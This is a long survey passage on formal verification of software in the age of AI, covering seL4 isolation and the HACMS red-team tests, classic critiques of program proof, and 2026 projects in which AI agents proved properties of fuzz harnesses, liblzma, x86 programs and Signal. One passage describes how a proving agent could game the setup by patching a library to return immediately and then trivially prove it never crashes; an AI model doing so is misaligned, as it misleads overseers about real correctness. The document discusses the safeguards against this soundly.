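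The evidence from 2026 indicates that today's models can prove useful properties of selected programs, though people often choose the properties. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) also reports that machine-checked proof made AI-speed development more productive. But it describes the work of one specialist in formal methods and does not claim that the result generalizes.

The claim that superintelligent AI could prove most of the world's code is a forecast. The Fermat project makes the forecast's premise about proof search quite plausible, since an AI far better than the best human experts would presumably find proofs, invariants and bugs much faster than Claude did. Other parts of the case depend on more than intelligence.

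A security proof depends on its specification, which Tegmark and Omohundro want people to control, with help from AI. They consider it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so someone has to decide whether that counts as a break-in. The proof also depends on a model of the machine. An AI can reason perfectly about a model of a chip and still be wrong about the chip if the manufacturer's description is inaccurate.

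Adoption is the least certain part of the case. Kleppmann points out that users often bear the cost of bugs, so developers may not pay for even a cheap proof, and he expects culture to become the main obstacle once the technology works. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* lists more specific reasons why defenders are slow to change software, including the regulation of medical devices, fear of lawsuits, compatibility with older systems and the need to avoid downtime. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that governments require makers of powerful hardware, by law, to ensure that it will not run any code without a proof that the code meets agreed safety standards. Omohundro accepts that the transition to provably safe systems could involve "great hardship and loss of life".

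## The case for proving only a core, and the case against relying on proof

Replacing the world's existing code may be the hardest part of the optimists' plan. Engineers could replace less of it by proving a small core correct, having that core control access to everything valuable, and confining the remaining code so that it does little harm when it fails. Critics of verification have a more basic objection. They think even a complete set of proofs would leave the important problems unsolved, because proofs are about mathematical descriptions rather than the real-world behavior that people care about.

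### A secure core and an insecure edge

Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain (a record kept jointly by many computers) that holds money and runs the programs controlling it. If a bug in one of those programs lets a thief take the money, the owner usually can't get it back. In *A shallow dive into formal verification*, Buterin (2026) predicts that software will split into a secure core and an insecure edge. The core would include at least part of the operating-system kernel, Ethereum itself, the systems that run connected devices and, he hopes, much of the hardware. Everything else would run in sandboxes, which block a program from using anything without explicit permission.

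Buterin expects AI to make the edge buggier, because it produces so much code so hastily. He accepts this, since a program with minor bugs is often better than no program. He would not accept that trade in the core. He wants developers to keep the core small, or even shrink it, and to use what they gain from AI to make it more secure.

He thinks proof works best where the goal is much simpler than the code. A STARK, for example, is a certificate that a computer ran a program correctly, which others can check without running the program again. STARK software is very complicated, but its main security property fits in a sentence: if the checker accepts a certificate that program P turns input x into output y, then P really does, unless someone has broken the underlying hash function.

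The Ethereum Virtual Machine, which runs the blockchain's programs, has no goal that simple. Developers aim to prove that a fast version, written in the processor's own instructions, behaves exactly like a slow version that people can read. Buterin admits that ten versions could be proved equivalent and still share a fatal flaw, though he thinks this is much less likely than a flaw in one of today's versions.

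He also collects cases in which proof failed to protect people. The oldest involves an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979. The sender squares the message, divides the result by n, which is the product of two large secret primes, and sends the remainder. Rabin showed that anyone who could decrypt messages without the key could also factor n, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer.

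Ronald Rivest soon pointed out that this reasoning also gives an attack. The attacker picks a number m, squares it and tricks the key's owner into decrypting the result. The square normally has four roots, so about half the time the owner returns a root r that is neither m nor −m. The greatest common divisor of m − r and n is then one of the secret primes. Rabin's theorem was correct, but it did not cover attackers who could get messages decrypted.

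Anyone who wants to prove only a core must decide where the core ends, and bugs can remain just outside it. In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that one version of libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, produced different keys and signatures on different machines from the same input. The bug was in code that nobody had finished proving, written for certain Arm processors.

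### How isolation contains unproved code

When an ordinary program accesses memory, a modern processor looks up the address in that program's table, which only the kernel can change. If the address is not in the table, the access fails. In seL4, a program also needs an access right for anything else it uses, including each channel to another program. The system's designer decides which rights each program starts with, and a program cannot create rights for itself. A program confined in this way is in its own partition.

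A messaging app has code that turns compressed photos into pixels. This code handles complicated data from strangers, so it is a good target for attackers. The designer could allow it only to read the photo and write the pixels. An attacker who took it over with a malicious photo could then draw the wrong picture, but could not read the user's messages. Nobody would have to prove anything about the photo code. seL4's integrity proof makes no assumption about what a confined program does, so it holds even if the attacker has rewritten the whole program.

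Isolation helps less when a program needs dangerous permissions to do its job. An email program must be able to read and send mail, so an attacker who controls it can send all of the owner's mail to a stranger. Devices can also break isolation, because many can write to memory without going through the processor's table, and seL4's proofs don't cover the hardware that restricts such writes.

### The HACMS aircraft

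DARPA, the research agency of the US military, tested this design in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, or HACMS. The programme's founding manager, the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter, and that Boeing engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. A "Red Team" of professional penetration testers attacked the aircraft before the work began and again as it progressed.

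At the start, the Red Team could have taken over the helicopter almost as easily as breaking into a home Wi-Fi network, according to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. The engineers then moved critical functions onto seL4. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* records that by August 2015 the quadcopter had an seL4 computer that handled communication and encryption. The same computer ran an untrusted copy of Linux in its own partition, and the engineers let the Red Team attack from there.

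The attackers had six weeks with the drone and more access to its network than real enemies could expect, but they could not disrupt its operation. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that hackers could still use unprotected Wi-Fi to interrupt the camera, but could not reach the flight controls or the component for authentication and encryption. For the helicopter, the Red Team wrote a virus to get in through a USB port used for storing flight data. DARPA reports that the attackers also failed to leave their partition during a flight, and that the two test pilots on board noticed no loss of performance.

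In August 2021, DARPA let hackers at the DEF CON conference attack the quadcopter, as Gernot Heiser (2021) told seL4's mailing list. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an attacker could still break into the video camera's software, but could not get from there to command and control. DARPA (2025) says that the HACMS tools are now public and that parts of the US government and industry have adopted them.

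This is good evidence for isolation, because professionals attacked the same aircraft before and after the change and got very different results. It does not show that better attackers would have failed too. The Red Team was human, had limited time, and was trying to get from one component to another. Isolation would not stop a component from misusing a channel it is allowed to use. The Little Bird's camera, for example, can lock onto a place on the ground and calculate its coordinates for the aircraft to circle. If hijacked camera software sent false coordinates, the kernel would deliver them correctly. The flight software would have to detect and reject them, which requires a specification of a reasonable order.

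If isolation works this well more generally, a few proved components could protect systems thousands of times their size. Most of the world's code would remain unproved, which might be acceptable in well-partitioned systems. But many existing programs give every part access to everything, so their owners would have to redesign them first.

### Proofs that nobody reads

The best-known attack on formal verification predates any widely used verified software. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) pointed out that mathematicians rarely come to believe a theorem by checking a formal deduction. They explain proofs to colleagues, referee them, restate them in their own terms and use the results elsewhere. This exposes errors, though sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before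 Percy Heawood found the flaw. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody will ever read them, so people can only accept them on faith.

Proof checkers resolve most of this, because they can check a proof however dull it is. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, pointed out in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989) that a checker is a single program, so people can examine it with great care. The social process now applies to checkers and specifications, which are much shorter than the proofs.

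De Millo and colleagues had considered automated verification and dismissed it. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into a verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". They predicted that this message would never appear for a real program, because every complex human artefact is imperfect. seL4 and CompCert have since refuted that prediction, and seL4's proof has only about a third as many lines per line of code as the imagined one.

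They also cited a result by Albert Meyer about a simple class of logical formulas. A computer that could decide every such formula up to a thousand bits long would have to fill the observable universe. But like Rice's theorem, this result limits only methods that must work in every case.

Other parts of the paper have held up better. People's wishes are informal and programs are formal, so at some point someone must translate one into the other without a proof that the translation is right. De Millo and colleagues added that a proof is a useful check only if the program and its specification have independent origins. When a proof fails, developers change the program or the specification to fit the other, and can end up with a specification that merely describes the program. An AI that wrote both could put the same misunderstanding into each. Buterin's remedy is to state the goal in several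 ways, for example by asking ten friends which properties the program should have and proving all of them.

The paper also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who are sure that a system cannot fail remove its safeguards, so any failure is massive. Its example was Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified. Developers can avoid this by keeping the safeguards. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, lists what seL4's developers still test, including code that the proof assumes is correct, the kernel's speed and whether its interface does what people intended. The warning applies most strongly to Buterin's core, because isolation limits the damage when the edge fails, but he accepts that everything fails if the core does.

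Finally, De Millo and colleagues argued that a proof might not carry over to a program that differs by a single line. One small change to the seL4 kernel led to long proof repairs, which partly supports their argument. AI could greatly reduce this problem by redoing the proofs after each change.

Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science, credits the paper with reducing funding for verification and discouraging students from entering the field. Forty years after the paper was published, Lipton (2019) reported that someone had wanted it left out of a collection of classic papers because they considered it a polemical overreach.

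### Programs as causes

The philosopher James Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In *Program Verification* (1988), he distinguished algorithms from programs. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is a physical cause, and people can learn what it will do only by observing it. Even a perfect proof of binary search cannot guarantee the right answer from a chip with a faulty transistor. Fetzer concluded that proof could not guarantee a program's performance, even in theory.

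A group of verification researchers replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that they had never aimed for an absolute guarantee. But some of the field's rhetoric had suggested one. In 1969 Hoare called programming an exact science because one could in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of running it "in any given environment". That deduction is only as good as the description of the environment. The logician Jon Barwise left out those four words when he quoted the passage in 1989, and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to complain.

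*Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989), the article that Dudley was correcting, still contains the best answer to Fetzer. Barwise argued that verification is applied mathematics, and that all theorems in applied mathematics are about models. An astronomer's theorems predict where a planet will be as long as the model fits the solar system. He thought that models of computers were better than most because people design computers and know how they work.

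That answer is more reassuring about accidents than about attacks. An attacker may try to put a computer into a state where the machine model fails, whereas nobody is trying to do this to the planets an astronomer models. A machine model could therefore be accurate through years of ordinary use and still fail against a determined attacker, especially a superintelligent one. Fetzer's point still holds as a limit on what a proof guarantees, and the phrase "in a stated machine model" makes that limit explicit.

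Fetzer later put his position more mildly. In an online discussion, he wrote that proofs give relative and inconclusive evidence about how a program will perform, and should be one method among several (*Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, 1990). He would accept a proof without tests for a Nintendo game, but not for a radiation therapy machine. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, replies that this argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. He adds that tests have a worse problem, because a driver can judge a car from a short trip, but a program can be like a car that explodes only if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

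### Guarantees about the physical world

Barwise also saw a gap between a computer system and its surroundings. Many failures occur because designers did not anticipate some situation or user, and he considered people far harder to model than computers.

Andrew Dickson makes a similar point against Tegmark and Omohundro in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs start from complete sets of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology do not have. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the initial state of the world, which would be very hard to collect. To prove that a DNA synthesizer could never make a dangerous virus, for example, someone would need a mathematical description of what makes a virus dangerous to the human body. Dickson is therefore extremely sceptical that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against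 major threats from AI. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also complains about papers that claim too much, though he likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other approaches.

Dickson's objection is strong against a claimed proof that a helicopter will never hurt anyone, but much weaker against a proof that the helicopter's camera software cannot reach its flight controls. The second property concerns only the states of a digital machine, which engineers built to follow simple rules. The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* describes two ways a system can be hacked. The program may fail to meet its specification, or the specification may fail to match the world. A proof rules out only the first kind of failure, but that kind makes up much more of the problem in software security than in biosecurity.

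### Software without a settled definition of correct

Many working programmers object, more practically, that nobody can say exactly what ordinary software should do. De Millo and colleagues gave the example of the French national railway's payroll, which involved more than 3,000 pay rates. They cited an estimate that user interfaces and error messages made up over half the code in production systems, and said that specifications for such systems changed daily or even hourly.

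Some requirements are hard to state mathematically. In the newsletter Computer Things, Hillel Wayne asks how to specify that people will see text as aligned. Equal character counts don't guarantee this, because in many fonts five capital Ms are much wider than five vertical bars. Other requirements depend on systems outside the proof. An online shop could prove that it calculates refunds correctly and still fail to pay them because its bank rejects the request.

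The best reply is that security often requires less than full correctness. Nobody needs to formalize 3,000 pay rates to prove that malformed input cannot corrupt the payroll program's memory. A rule that employees can see only their own salaries is short and can stay the same when the pay rates change. Someone at the railway would still have to decide on exceptions for managers and accountants, so evidence on how well people and AI write such rules matters a great deal.

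This reply doesn't cover every attack. Suppose the shop's rules let customers combine discounts until the price falls below zero. A thief could then take money from the shop while its software does exactly what the specification requires. To prevent this, someone would have to notice the problem and forbid it in the specification, perhaps each time the shop adds a new discount.

### Where the three views part

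The optimists, the defenders of a small core and the critics can all accept that a correctly checked proof is valid. They disagree about how much it would achieve, and the critics do not all share the same objections. Their differences come down to five questions:

| Question | Prove most code | Prove a core | Do not rely on proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI write the proofs? | Yes, if developers also rewrite code that is hard to prove. | Yes, for components whose goals are simpler than their code. | Perhaps, but constant changes and messy programs will make it difficult. |
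| What will proofs cost, and who will adopt them? | AI and shared components will make proofs cheap, though laws may have to require them. | Owners need fewer proofs, but must divide their systems into partitions. | For most software, bugs will still cost less than specifying and proving everything. |
| Who can write the specifications? | People can, with help from AI. | People can, if they choose simple goals and state them in several ways. | For much everyday software, nobody can write a complete and stable one. |
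| Can people trust the parts that a proof takes for granted? | Yes, if they keep those parts small and check them independently. | Yes, if the core stays small and eventually includes hardware. | Not completely, because no proof can show that a model matches the physical world. |
| How many attacks exploit flaws in code? | Enough to justify proving most of it, especially as AI gets better at finding flaws. | Enough to justify a proved core, with isolation to limit the damage elsewhere. | Perhaps too few, if attackers can steal passwords, deceive people or misuse what the software allows. |

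## Proving that existing libraries do not crash

There is now more direct evidence on whether AI can write the proofs than on any other question that divides the three views. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published an experiment in which Claude proved theorems about 123 open-source libraries that nobody had designed for proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) concludes that verification is no longer impractical for most real-world projects. The experiment supports that conclusion for one kind of property, which is that a library does not crash when a program uses it in a particular way.

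### Turning a test into a theorem

Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously runs fuzz tests on open-source software. To take part, a project's developers write a fuzz harness, a short function that receives a string of bytes and passes it to the library. OSS-Fuzz runs the harness on many semi-random strings and reports any that cause a crash.

The C library cJSON, for example, reads and writes JSON, a text format that web services use to exchange data. Its harness treats the first four bytes of its input as on/off options and the rest as JSON text. It parses the text, prints the result, strips the spaces from a copy if one option is on, and frees the memory. It never compares the printed text with the original, so the library could get every number wrong and still pass.

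The experiment in *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used such harnesses as specifications. The theorem is that the harness finishes normally on every string shorter than 64 MB. Software generates the entire theorem from the compiled harness.

C does not check memory accesses, so "does not crash" would normally be a weak property. The pipeline strengthens it with two tools that OSS-Fuzz already uses. AddressSanitizer adds checks to the program's memory accesses and stops the program if an address is not in use. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer does the same for operations that the C standard leaves undefined, such as overflowing a signed integer. With these checks, a program that never crashes is also free of most memory errors. AddressSanitizer misses a few because it checks whether a byte is in use, but not whether the pointer should be able to reach it. A stray read that lands inside another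 live block passes the check, so a proof that no check ever fails does not rule out such reads.

The pipeline then combines the library, the harness and the standard C library into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. Theorem supplied the machine model, which describes the processor and how Linux runs a process. The proof covers every response from Linux that the model allows and every way of arranging the program in memory. Because the proof is about machine code, a compiler bug cannot invalidate it.

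### Proving, patching and proving again

A Claude agent receives the theorem and tries to write a proof in Rocq. If it finds a real bug, the theorem is false, so the agent patches the library. The pipeline then compiles the patched version and generates a new theorem about its machine code, which the agent tries to prove. The agent succeeds when Rocq's kernel accepts a proof.

Letting the prover change the program creates a loophole. Claude could add a line that makes the library return immediately, then correctly prove that it never crashes. The kernel would accept the proof because the theorem would be true. The experimenters therefore penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged every patch for auditing. If a patch provably changes behavior only on inputs that used to cause a crash, it is probably a genuine repair. But this safeguard depends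 on the scoring and the audit, so the optimists' premise that nobody has to trust the AI holds for the proofs in this experiment but not entirely for the patches.

Claude finished proofs for 239 harnesses, or about two per library. Smith reports 180 million lines of proof, an average of about 750,000 per harness. Lim and colleagues give 600,000 as typical, so some proofs must be much longer than the rest. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) says Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for the project. Most of the lines beyond the 180 million are probably from failed attempts and from proofs that became useless when a patch changed the machine code.

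The 239 harnesses include only those that Claude proved, so calculating a success rate would also require the number it tried and failed to prove. The 123 libraries are only some of the more than 1,000 projects that OSS-Fuzz tests, so they may also be easier to prove than average.

The attempts revealed hundreds of bugs, more than one per library on average, in software that OSS-Fuzz was already testing. Some had gone unnoticed for years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Other bugs appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try because short inputs run faster. Suppose a library reserves 64 bytes of memory for each byte of input and stores the total in a signed 32-bit integer. Once the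 input reaches about 33.5 million bytes, the total overflows, as the sum of two indices did in binary search.

These bugs may be the most immediately useful result, because developers can fix them without trusting or understanding the proofs. The theorems apply only to the patched libraries, so someone who runs an older version gets no guarantee.

### What the theorems leave out

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as a normal exit with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. An assertion is a check that developers write into a program to stop it if a condition is false. Some harnesses use assertions to test more than crashing. If a harness compresses data, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, the theorem also covers that equality. cJSON's harness does not make such a comparison,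 so its theorem does not rule out wrong output.

In one case, according to OpenNET, Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows the published definition of the zlib format. This is a proof of functional correctness for existing code, and it needed a much more detailed specification than a fuzz harness provides.

The machine model covers only a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in rather than loaded at startup, and it does not include faults in real hardware. Using RISC-V is also a significant restriction because many libraries contain separate fast routines for Intel and Arm processors, which a RISC-V build leaves out. The libcrux bug that made keys differ between machines was in this kind of code.

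The main objection from Lim and colleagues, however, would remain even on a perfect model of every processor. A harness uses the library in one way, while real programs use it in many. They illustrate this with a small library that opens a block of data, reads from it in pieces and closes it. In outline, the function that reads is:

```
read(h, buffer, len):
    if h.pos >= h.size:  return 0
    if len > h.size:     len = h.size
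    copy len bytes, starting at h.data + h.pos, into buffer
    h.pos = h.pos + len
    return len
```

Here h.size is the length of the data and h.pos is the number of bytes the caller has already read. The third line is meant to stop the caller from reading past the end, but it compares the request with the total size instead of the number of bytes left.

Suppose the data is 64 bytes long and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The first call copies bytes 0 to 39 and sets h.pos to 40. On the second call, 40 is still less than 64, so the function neither stops nor shortens the request. It copies bytes 40 to 79, and the last 16 of them come from whatever follows the data in memory. An attacker may be able to use a bug like this to steal secrets.

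The harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. During that read h.pos is zero, so the number of bytes left equals the total size and the faulty line gives the right answer. Claude could correctly prove that this harness never crashes on any input, but the library would still have a bug that any ordinary program could trigger.

Lim and colleagues invented this library, so it shows that the gap exists but not how many of the 123 real libraries have bugs in that gap. They have also worked on fuzzing for a decade and are promoting an alternative. They describe a harness as a single sequence of calls, which is slightly too strong for cJSON, where four options select among several sequences. But their objection is sound, and describing the result as "Claude verified cJSON" would wrongly suggest that the theorem gives a guarantee for every program that uses cJSON.

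Their alternative is a harness that treats its input as a list of calls to make, such as "open, read 40 bytes, read 40 bytes, close" or a much longer sequence. Reading before opening would crash the program through the caller's fault, which would make the theorem false for every library, so the harness tracks what is open and skips any call that breaks the library's rules. A theorem about this harness covers every program that follows the rules. The theorem is false for the library above, so trying to prove it should expose the bug.

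AI agents wrote these harnesses. One agent worked out each library's rules from its code and documentation, a second wrote the harness, and a third expressed the rules about call order in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "no read ever happens before an open". The researchers checked the results by hand, published harnesses for 29 libraries, and invited others to prove them. Proving them will be harder than what Claude did in October, because each proof needs invariants that hold after any number of calls in any permitted order.

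### Why the proofs are so long

The cJSON entry point involves 391 lines of C, and its proof is reportedly about 630,000 lines long. That is about 1,600 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4 and 67 for the proof that De Millo and colleagues imagined in 1979.

Much of the proof probably concerns code outside cJSON. OpenNET reports that a typical program in the experiment has 18,000 RISC-V instructions. If the cJSON program is about that size, it has about 46 instructions for each line of C, several times as many as a compiler normally produces. The extra instructions must come from the sanitizers' checks, the code that starts the program and the standard C library. For instance, cJSON reads a number with a single call to a C library function that converts decimal text into the processor's binary format. That conversion is intricate, and a proof about machine code has to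 cover all of it, whereas a proof about C source could assume that the function works.

The typical figures also work out to about 33 lines of proof per instruction. Even a simple instruction needs a long proof because the proof must account for the rest of the program's state. When cJSON stores one character, for example, the proof must show that the address is inside the right buffer and that the sanitizer's check therefore passes. It must also show that the store does not change anything else the program relies on, such as the record of where to continue when the current function ends.

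Other facts need an invariant. cJSON's parser calls itself once for each level of nested brackets, and each call uses some of the memory that Linux sets aside for the program's stack. A malicious 64 MB file of only opening brackets would exhaust the stack and crash the program if cJSON did not give up after 1,000 levels. The proof has to track the current depth through every call and show that 1,000 levels fit in the stack.

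A separate project, *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026), measured how much of an AI-written proof is repetition. Agents based on Claude Code proved properties of the C source of liblzma, the compression library behind the xz file format, using Rocq and CompCert's definition of C.

| Proof | Lines of C | Lines of proof | Lines of proof per line of C |
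|---|---:|---:|---:|
| seL4, functional correctness | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 |
| liblzma, `lzma2_decode` | 98 | 5,643 | 58 |
| liblzma, `lzma_decode` | 338 | 183,268 | 542 |
| cJSON entry point | 391 | about 630,000 | about 1,600 |

The two liblzma functions differ in the table almost entirely because of macros, named pieces of text that the compiler copies in wherever the name appears. `lzma_decode` can run out of input in the middle of a symbol, and it must then save its state and return. The original code does this by jumping to a shared section of the function. The proof tools do not support such jumps, so the team replaced them with a macro. The compiler makes 32 copies of it, which account for about 65% of the compiled function, and the proof establishes the function's entire postcondition again for each copy. Expansion turns 338 lines of C into 1,934. Shlyakhtun and colleagues found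 that both functions needed about 38 lines of proof per basic statement.

The agents also repeated themselves. In the 28 files that make up most of the larger proof, about 42% of the lines belong to blocks that appear word for word in more than one file. One argument with 18 parts appears 63 times. A human expert would probably have proved it once as a lemma and cited it.

The length of an AI's proof is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty. Length still matters for checking the proof, because a single file in this project could take hours and 20 GB of memory to check. After finishing the proofs, the agents made most of the files they went back to at least 30% faster to check.

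### Rewriting and specifying a decoder

The liblzma team proved stronger theorems about much less code. They verified 22 functions of the decoder, the part that decompresses files, and five supporting functions. They proved that if a function's precondition holds, the function never does anything that CompCert's definition of C rules out, including invalid memory accesses, and any result it returns matches a mathematical model of the decoder. The Anthropic and Theorem proofs contain no such model, but they do show that the program finishes. A liblzma function could run forever and still satisfy its theorem.

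The team considered the database SQLite, the programming language Lua and the compression library Brotli, but these were too large or relied on features of C that the proof tools did not support. liblzma used a few of those features too, so the team rewrote parts of it. In the original `lzma_decode`, for example, the program can jump into the middle of a loop. The theorems apply to the rewritten source. Extending them to the released library would require showing that the two versions behave identically.

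The proofs also assume that the functions for allocating and freeing memory are correct. Each function's proof relies on the specifications of the functions it calls, but the 22 theorems do not by themselves establish that all these specifications fit together.

The work did uncover a flaw, which occurs when a program calls one of the decoders with no input. The code then adds zero to a null pointer (one that points to nothing), which is undefined behavior in the version of the C standard the team used. The theorem for `lzma_decode` avoids the problem with a precondition that excludes such calls.

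Proving `lzma_decode` took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days. In a typical session, an agent added a few hundred steps to the proof before filling its context (the text a model can work with at one time), then left notes for the next agent. A different agent assigned the work and rechecked each file. When a proof was too large for one agent, a tool extracted part of it as a separate lemma for another agent to prove.

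People wrote the models and specifications, and agents could not change either without approval. One agent got stuck because an invariant allowed a state in which the decoder was about to copy uncompressed data while its inner part was only half set up. The agent stopped work on that goal, explained why the C code could never reach that state, and proposed an extra clause to exclude it. The person responsible for the specification checked the argument and approved the clause. Agents then repaired the proof in nine places that had to establish the stronger invariant.

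The team also tested the model before trying to prove that the C code matched it. They recorded the decoder's state at the start and end of individual calls, ran the model on the same inputs and compared the results. They made six corrections as a result, before agents worked on the corresponding proofs. Such tests can show that a model is wrong, but a person still has to decide what it should describe.

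Shlyakhtun and colleagues' study is good evidence that agents can construct very long proofs about existing C code. It does not establish how much expert labour the agents saved, because the researchers do not report how many hours people spent on the work, and nobody has verified the same code without AI.

In 2024 someone hid a backdoor in xz by tampering with the files that developers use to build and release it, so a proof about the decoder's source code would not have caught the attack.

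### An ordinary Linux program on x86

Most people run libraries like these on x86 or Arm processors with the C library glibc, but Anthropic and Theorem used RISC-V and musl, a much simpler C library. A week after they published, the security company Zellic announced the first results of a project with V12 to prove properties of x86 programs that use glibc. Leip (2026) believes this work includes the first published machine-checked proof to cover such a program from start to finish (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

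The Lean proof covers the program from when Linux loads it until it exits, including start-up, memory allocation, input and output. Even a trivial program is hard to verify at this level. Before a plain C program reaches its own first line, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V. glibc also includes several versions of common functions and picks one to suit the processor. To compare two pieces of text during start-up, musl needs 14 instructions with 4 jumps. The version of this comparison function that glibc chose on Zellic's machine has 316 instructions with 45 jumps, and uses special instructions that process many bytes at a time.

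The theorem is that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. It allows glibc to crash or get stuck during start-up, but still limits what the program may do in that case, such as what it may print. The theorem also assumes that:

- the processor is the exact model in Zellic's test machine;
- the small piece of code that Linux places in every process is either missing or identical to the one on that machine;
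- Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory;
- nothing outside the program interferes with it, and nobody has changed glibc's optional settings.

An attacker could try to make some of these assumptions false, for example by using up the computer's memory. Assuming an exact processor is a more basic limitation, because glibc may pick a different version of a function on another processor, and the proof may not cover that version. Zellic's model also leaves out threads and, like Anthropic and Theorem's, requires the program to include all its libraries.

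Zellic started in mid-September 2026 and had a usable model of x86 and a first complete proof about six weeks later. This suggests that RISC-V was chosen for convenience and that the approach isn't fundamentally limited to it. But Zellic has so far proved properties of a few programs, while Claude proved 239 harnesses. Nobody has yet shown that proofs for x86 and glibc can scale in the same way.

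### Where the human work went

All three projects relied on experts, but at different points. Anthropic and Theorem's experts mostly did reusable work, such as building the machine model and the software that generates theorems. Jason Gross, one of the 15 authors, also worked on Fiat-Crypto, the verified cryptography in Chrome. An existing fuzz harness served as the specification for each new library, so the remaining human work was largely auditing patches. Zellic likewise combined AI with what Leip calls "expert human guidance" to build a model and proof tools for many programs. The liblzma team had to write or approve a specification for every function, which is slower but gave them a theorem about the decoder's output.

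The October experiment scaled so well partly because the property it proved needs almost no new specification. The same approach could probably extend to thousands more libraries that already have fuzz tests. Proving that a library gives the right answers, or that it is safe in any program that follows its rules, would require people or AI to specify much more about each library.

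## Proving that Signal keeps its messages secret

A messaging program can run for years without crashing and still let a stranger read the messages. To rule this out, a proof has to cover an attacker who can read, delay, alter and invent messages, and who sometimes steals keys. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind published such a proof for libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. AI agents wrote the whole proof. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues report in *AlphaProof Code* (2026) that it is the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

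### What Signal promises

Signal's protocol starts with a handshake called PQXDH, which gives two people a shared secret key. A procedure called the Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys as they talk.

Both rely on Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Alice picks a secret number a and publishes aG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve and aG is G added to itself a times. Bob picks b and publishes bG. Alice computes a(bG) and Bob computes b(aG), which are the same point. Nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find that point from aG and bG alone. A large quantum computer could do it, so PQXDH mixes in another secret from an algorithm designed to resist quantum attacks.

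Bob may be offline when Alice first writes to him, so each user uploads a bundle of public keys, including a long-term identity key, to the server in advance (Said and Morio, *From Specs to Apps*, 2026). Alice's program fetches Bob's bundle and completes its side of the handshake without him.

DeepMind's main theorems concern three properties. Authentication means that if Bob's program accepts a message as Alice's, Alice's program really sent it.

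Forward secrecy means that old messages stay secret even if an attacker steals the current keys. In outline, the program computes each key from the previous one with a one-way function F, so k₂ = F(k₁) and k₃ = F(k₂), and then erases the old key. An attacker who steals k₃ can compute k₄ but cannot run F backwards to find k₂.

Post-compromise security means that new messages become secret again some time after a theft. F alone can't achieve this, because the thief can keep computing later keys. The two programs therefore regularly exchange fresh Diffie–Hellman values and mix the result into their keys. A thief who only listens does not know the new secret and can't compute the new keys. But a thief who also controls the network during the exchange can use the stolen keys to pass off their own value as Bob's and keep access to the conversation. The theorem applies only if the attacker does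 not interfere with the next key update, as the news site anoni.net (2026) notes in *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats*.

### Symbolic and computational proofs

Cryptographers prove such properties in two ways, and DeepMind's agents used both.

A symbolic proof treats messages as expressions instead of strings of bits. Encrypting m with key k gives the expression senc(m, k). The attacker can collect every expression that crosses the network and has a fixed list of moves, such as obtaining m from senc(m, k) and k. The protocol keeps m secret if no sequence of moves produces it. The proof assumes perfect encryption, so without k the expression senc(m, k) reveals nothing. Software has automated such proofs for years. *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages* (Symbolic Software, 2026) uses a model of Signal similar to one its author analyzed in 2016.

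Real encryption is imperfect, because an attacker might guess a key by luck or find a pattern in the encrypted bits. In a computational proof, messages are bits and the attacker can be any algorithm with limited computing time. Secrecy is typically defined by a game. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, the program picks one at random and encrypts it, and the attacker guesses which one it was. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the protocol is secure if no such attacker can do noticeably better.

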